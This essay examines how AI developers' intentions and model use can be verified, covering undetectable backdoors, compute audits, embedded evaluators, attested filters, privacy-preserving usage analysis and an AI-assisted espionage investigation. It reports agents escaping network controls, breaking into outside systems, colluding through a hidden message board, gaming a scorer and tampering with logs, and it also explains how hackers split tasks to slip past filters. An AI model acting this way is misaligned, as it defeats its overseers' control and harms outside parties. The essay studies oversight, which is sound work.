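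The vaccine laboratory and the weapons laboratory each produce a proof from the same public input *x*, the same witness *w* and some fresh random numbers, so a check that accepts one 99 per cent of the time also accepts the other 99 per cent of the time. If the verifier believed beforehand that one such laboratory in 1,000 had hostile aims, it should still believe that after the proof passes. Giving up privacy wouldn't help, because full copies of the weights, data and code would be the same in both cases.

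Real laboratories with opposite aims would probably make some different choices. The weapons laboratory might add data on how viruses spread through the air, which a verifier could notice. But a vaccine laboratory could have good reasons to want the same data, and a weapons laboratory that expected an inspection could copy an innocent training run exactly and do the incriminating work later, when it used the model. Training data are better evidence of what a model can do than of why somebody built it. A verifier could therefore check compliance with a rule against training on certain data, but the rule would apply to both laboratories.

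### How courts infer intent

Conduct does seem to reveal intent, since courts regularly use it to decide what people intended. If a man buys a tonne of fertiliser under a false name, owns no farm and has written to a friend about blowing up a bridge, a jury can infer what the fertiliser was for.

The purchase itself is the same as a farmer's, so the jury relies on the false name, the missing farm and the letter. The equivalent evidence about an AI developer would be its emails, budget and contracts, and what its staff say under questioning. For example, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi* summarises emails obtained by the New York Times, in which two OpenAI employees warned senior managers that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during safety tests. According to the article, managers told staff to finish the tests as fast as possible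 so that the models could be released on time. Emails like these can show what managers knew, which no proof about the tests themselves could do.

A court can order a company to hand over evidence of its intentions, such as internal emails, and can punish witnesses who lie, but a customer or a rival state can't. The developer could cryptographically commit to its emails and prove that none of them mentions weapons, but it could leave some emails out, or its managers could talk in person. An innocent laboratory might also fail that test, because people who work on defences against biological weapons routinely write about weapons. Somebody has to read the messages in context, which means the developer gives up much of the privacy that the proof was supposed to protect.

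### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden behaviour that a secret input switches on. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) can contain backdoors that no efficient method can detect.

Whether a malicious developer can hide a backdoor depends on what the verifier can see. If the verifier can only send inputs and read the outputs, the developer can hide a backdoor in any model. If the verifier also has the weights and the training data, this has been proved possible only for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. With these algorithms, a developer who controls the random numbers can plant the backdoor even while following a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data.

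The result for a verifier with full access shows that a proof of the training procedure can be valid even when the developer has planted a backdoor, though it doesn't show that every backdoor in a large language model is undetectable. If the developer and verifier generated the random seed together, the developer couldn't control the randomness as this particular backdoor requires, but it might still hide something in the data.

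### Banned by purpose, checked by quantity

Some arms control rules already depend on purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Plants that make more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year have to be declared, and inspectors can compare a large plant's records with what it actually produces, so they don't have to work out what its managers are thinking. Each country may keep no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses, such as sarin, for permitted purposes.

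The quantity of a chemical can indicate its purpose, because an army needs far more nerve agent than a laboratory that tests gas masks. The quantity of compute is less informative, because a virus model needs the same amount whether it is meant for developing vaccines or weapons. Copying a finished model takes almost no resources, so there is also no stockpile to measure. A compute limit can still restrict how capable models become, but it restricts a vaccine laboratory as much as a weapons laboratory.

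Biological weapons are a closer comparison. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, cited in an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, point out that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification. The article attributes this partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, which the technology made harder to settle. A large computing cluster is easier to find than a fermenter, but it can also serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. An inspector trying to tell these uses apart could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

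### Sorting compute by what it is for

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a check that comes closer to judging a developer's purpose. They want companies to use less of their compute to make AI more capable and more of it for other things, such as serving customers. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour a similar shift away from the riskiest research if automated AI research crosses an agreed danger threshold.

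The method has four steps:

1. The company logs all its computing work. Each entry records the chip-hours and, depending on the type of work, details such as who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether the results feed into training.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and staff then sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities", and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
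3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, while one that is slowing down uses 20 per cent for that research and 51 per cent to serve customers.

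They concede that this basic version could not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate, though not from a trial, that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities might really be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more than it admitted.

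The 30 project descriptions would help detect crude cheating. If a tenth of the compute labelled "non-capabilities" really went to capabilities projects, a random sample weighted by compute would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them, though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

Capabilities work could be hard to recognise even when a company is honest. Suppose a team trains a model to find mistakes in other models' code. The team wants to catch sabotage, but the company could use the same model to score answers in reinforcement learning and so train a model that writes better code. Dean and Larsen would count this as capabilities work, because their category includes anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Their rule sensibly depends on effects rather than motives, but the company has to label the work before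 anyone knows its effects, and a strict reading could put a lot of safety research in the restricted category.

Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use the unrestricted category to make large gains in capability, but this leaves open what counts as large. Measuring an error rate also requires a correct label to compare against. If two competent auditors disagree about a tenth of the projects, an error rate of 6 per cent against one auditor's labels could be considerably higher against the other's.

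Companies' existing accounts are not detailed enough to settle this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. That figure combines safety research with capabilities research, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its shared compute between training, research and serving.

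### Limits that work whatever the plan

A verifier can avoid some of these arguments about intent by making the unwanted activity physically difficult, such as by slowing the links between groups of chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections that carry perhaps 100 megabytes a second. A developer's secret plan to start a large training run the next day would then matter much less.

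Rules about the use of compute can do something similar. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. The government would have to count only inference for outside customers, since a company could use its own models to do research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the compute a company uses for research and development. An auditor would no longer have to separate safety research from capabilities research, but the cap would restrict both. If the government exempted safety research, the auditor would have to separate them again.

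None of these limits would reveal what the virus model was for. A laboratory that already had the model could run it on ordinary hardware without exceeding any of the limits, and its customers might misuse the model even if the laboratory meant well.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the company

To learn what a developer intends, a verifier needs people who can read internal documents and talk to staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems, training processes and safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

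An earlier trial at OpenAI shows what such access can achieve. For three weeks in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, each had one researcher in the company's offices. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact to protect sensitive material. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

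In November, OpenAI announced a larger programme with four organisations, and many safety researchers complained that it fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to give deeper access over time.

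The terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, are especially relevant to intent, and the blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. But an evaluator is likely to learn the purpose of a run in conversation and find it hard to establish any other way.

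An honest company might also impose these restrictions to protect its trade secrets, which an evaluator with an employee's access could take to a competitor. The evaluators' scope is a separate problem because, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

A whistleblower doesn't need an agreed scope, and may have attended the meeting where managers decided what a model was for. But the company can't control which secrets come out, and the employee may lose their job. OpenAI recently fired three safety employees, apparently over how they shared information with outside researchers, according to thezvi, who worries that this will discourage others. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in the US Congress might support legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

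### Sincere and still wrong

Even if a verifier knew exactly what a developer intended, it would still be exposed to the developer's mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says these actions went against the goals of the tasks it had given the models.

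*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two METR researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated through an improvised message board. The agents discovered a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats.

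Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that staff traced the alert to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. If an inspector had asked them that day whether it was under control, they would presumably have said yes and passed even a perfect lie detector test. The emails about poor monitoring make OpenAI look careless, but they don't suggest that anyone there wanted to attack Hugging Face.

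The agents also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt. If a model succeeded in altering the records of its own training, the developer could commit to a false log in good faith, and investigating the developer's motives would not reveal the error. Traffic records kept outside the developer's systems would be more likely to reveal it.

A model can harm outsiders even if its developer sincerely plans never to release it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

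## Following what happens to a model after release

Once outsiders can use a model, the harm it does depends largely on how they use it, and whoever runs the model holds the evidence of that use. A developer can run the model for users directly, let another company host it, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Release | Who holds prompts and replies | Who knows the customer | What the developer can do about misuse |
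|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serves the model | The developer | The developer | Block the account or change the filters |
| Another company hosts it | The host | The host | Ask the host to act, or end the contract |
| Anyone can download the weights | Whoever runs a copy, if they keep records | Often nobody | Almost nothing about existing copies |

Even a developer that serves its own model may not know all its users. If a customer builds a medical app on the service, the developer can identify the app's maker but perhaps not the patients. If another company hosts a closed model for the developer, that company holds the logs, and the developer sees only what their contract allows. If the weights are public, a host may only have to accept a licence and may send the developer no records. The website that distributes the weights may have a record of who downloaded them, but not of what those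 people did with them or whom they gave copies to.

### Proving that a filter ran

Many services run a filter that checks prompts and replies for dangerous content. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that a particular filter checked a particular reply. The developer puts a public program containing the filter into a TEE, then loads its private AI agent into that program. With each reply, the TEE can issue an attestation that includes a hash of the prompt and reply.

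In tests on Amazon's cloud, replies and filter checks took 34 per cent longer on average with a TEE than without one, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost only 19 cents an hour, though that was 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary one.

The filter was much less reliable than the proof. It caught 54 per cent of the unsafe messages in a public test set, and about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A dishonest developer could also study the public filter and design an agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their method as proof of safety. In their tests, the filter was a model run by an outside service, so the attestation showed that the program had requested a judgement from the service, but not which model produced it.

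A proof for one reply also doesn't show that the filter checks every request. Ordinary users could set their software to reject replies without a valid proof. But someone who wants help with a weapon would be glad to get an unfiltered reply, so a regulator can't rely on users to report a second, unfiltered service.

### Showing that logs were kept or deleted

A provider can show that it has kept its logs by putting them in a Merkle tree and regularly giving an auditor the root hash. The auditor still needs evidence that the provider logged every request, for example from an attested program that writes each log entry before it releases the reply.

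Deletion is harder to prove, because a provider that shows an empty disk could have a copy elsewhere. The provider could instead use an attested program that encrypts each conversation with a key kept inside the TEE and destroys the key after 30 days. Any remaining copies would then be unreadable, as long as the program never released the text or the key and nobody broke into the TEE.

Gloria Z proposes combining these checks. Every request would have to pass through filters, access controls and logging inside a TEE, and a second private system would decide what to do about anything the filters flagged. Users could prove that they were old enough, or had permission to use the model, without the provider linking their identity to their conversations. The timing and volume of encrypted requests could still reveal some users' identities.

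The extra computing seems manageable. Chrapek and colleagues ran a system that looks up documents before answering, along with its database, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and measured an overhead of about 7 per cent. But the same machine could also run a second, unmonitored copy of the model.

### Counting uses without reading conversations

A provider may also want to know what people use its model for without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. One AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a description of each remaining group, and another check removes any description that still contains private information.

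Clio put 94 per cent of 19,476 made-up conversations with known topics in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. An internal audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. According to Anthropic (2026), each group studied about 250,000 conversations and saw only the categories and their percentages. The groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. A badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and such mistakes were hard to notice because nobody could read the originals. Some questions that had worked well on a public set of conversations gave misleading results on real Claude traffic.

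Anthropic also altered or removed a few categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5 per cent of categories and conversations in each study. The pilot did not include data from business customers or from companies that use the API to build Claude into their own software. An outsider who wants to know how often Claude is misused therefore has to trust Anthropic's choice of data, its software and its editing.

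Clio's privacy protections depend on several AI models working correctly. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on made-up medical conversations mixed with real chats. They assumed an attacker who knew a few facts about the target and could add chats to the data and read the published summaries. The attacker could recover the target's illness in up to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the models inside Clio, and was almost always right when naming one. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, the recovery rate was 2 per cent.

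Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how practical the attack was. Outside auditors it later hired could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider outsiders who add their own chats. Kairouz also helped develop a rival tool at Google, but the weakness his team found is a good reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on how an AI model behaves.

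### Three dangerous cases in a noisy count

Differential privacy offers such a guarantee by adding random noise to published results. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first tool of this kind for summarising chatbot use. The tool adds noise to the size of each group of conversations and skips groups that appear too small. A number called epsilon (*ε*) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. At an epsilon of 0.1, this factor is about 1.105.

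The software can protect a count by adding a random whole number *k*, positive or negative, chosen with probability proportional to *e*<sup>−*ε*|*k*|</sup>. When *ε* is 0.1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 14.

Suppose a regulator asks in how many conversations last week users sought help with making a nerve agent. The true answer is three, but the published answer could easily be 15 or −10. To limit false alarms to 1 per cent of weeks without cases, the regulator would have to ignore every published count below 40. In weeks with three cases, the published count would reach 40 only 1.3 per cent of the time.

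A more sophisticated test of the published count wouldn't help. Three conversations can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.35, so an alarm with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can detect them at most 1.35 per cent of the time. Differential privacy hides individual conversations by design, whether they are dangerous or innocent.

A weaker privacy setting would help somewhat. At an epsilon of 1, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4. An alarm set at four would go off in 27 per cent of weeks with three cases and 1.3 per cent of weeks with none. The regulator still wouldn't know which conversations to investigate. Even the stricter setting's error of 14 would hardly matter in a count of 30,000 people who asked for help with tax returns.

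In *Calliope*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Google tool at epsilons of 0.1, 1 and 10. It gave more useful descriptions than Urania, especially at the strictest setting of 0.1, but processing over a million short messages cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania. The tool is designed to suppress rare keywords. It also divides its epsilon among several steps, so with two levels of topics and a total epsilon of 0.1, the noise in each group's size would have a standard deviation of about 57.

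The guarantee in these tests covers one conversation at a time. If somebody had 20 conversations, removing all of them could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. Protecting a user's whole history would require more noise and, according to Cohen and colleagues, more experiments.

### How Anthropic investigated an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how much more information investigators need to find real misuse. In mid-September 2025, the company detected hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but the report doesn't give the evidence.

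The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. A filter that checked one request at a time would probably have let most of them through, and a valid proof that the filter had run would not have changed that.

The sustained activity eventually exposed the hackers. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, with several operations per second. Investigators concluded from the volume, pace and pattern of activity that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work with little human direction. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned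 affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

A log containing only times, account numbers and message sizes might have been enough to detect suspicious activity. But warning the victims required identifying them, which meant looking at the content of the messages or the network addresses in it. The transcripts alone weren't enough to establish the damage, because Claude's output sometimes included false claims of having obtained working passwords.

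### Use that escapes the monitor

This case was relatively easy to investigate because the hackers used a service whose operator had all the records. Even then, Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude. If the hackers had planned the attack with one company's model and written the code with another's, each company would have seen only part of it. Spreading the requests over hundreds of accounts would also have made the pattern harder to spot.

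A model's operator also sees little of what people do with its replies. The same description of a software flaw can help a defender repair it or an attacker exploit it. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged some ordinary programming questions related to security, but flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes. Clio helped Anthropic find such weaknesses, but its developers say it can't determine what a user intends, prove that a type of misuse is absent or reliably find a single extreme case.

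Once a model's weights have been downloaded, an investigator may have no operator to ask. A user can run the model on their own computer without the filter or the logging program. Some tests can recognise a fine-tuned copy, but only if the investigator can find it and send it questions. The same problems arise if somebody steals the weights of a closed model.

### Whether someone must be able to identify users

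Gloria Z argues that preventing misuse may not require companies to collect personal data or monitor chats, because an attested program could apply the rules to everyone automatically. She considers the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst ways that governance could go wrong. A database linking millions of people to their medical and political questions would tempt governments and hackers.

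Anthropic's practice suggests that serious cases need more than this. For general research, Anthropic promises that employees have no access to raw conversations through Clio. For safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and links the results to accounts. A few authorised employees can then read conversations the company has flagged. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

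An attested program could do part of this work without revealing who the users are. It could compare accounts inside the TEE and block those that appeared to be working together. This might be enough for spam, but not for espionage, where investigators have to warn victims and the police may need to find the people responsible. Even the names on the accounts may not lead police to those people, since a state's hackers can register under false names.

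Process checks are therefore probably enough to show that a provider ran its filter and kept its promises about logs. They aren't enough to investigate a serious attack, because investigators must be able to connect requests to accounts and read some of them. A provider could preserve most of its users' privacy by requiring two people to approve each search and recording it in a log that an outside auditor checks. There would still be a gap for customers with "Zero Retention" agreements, because Anthropic also excludes at least some of their accounts from Clio's safety investigations.
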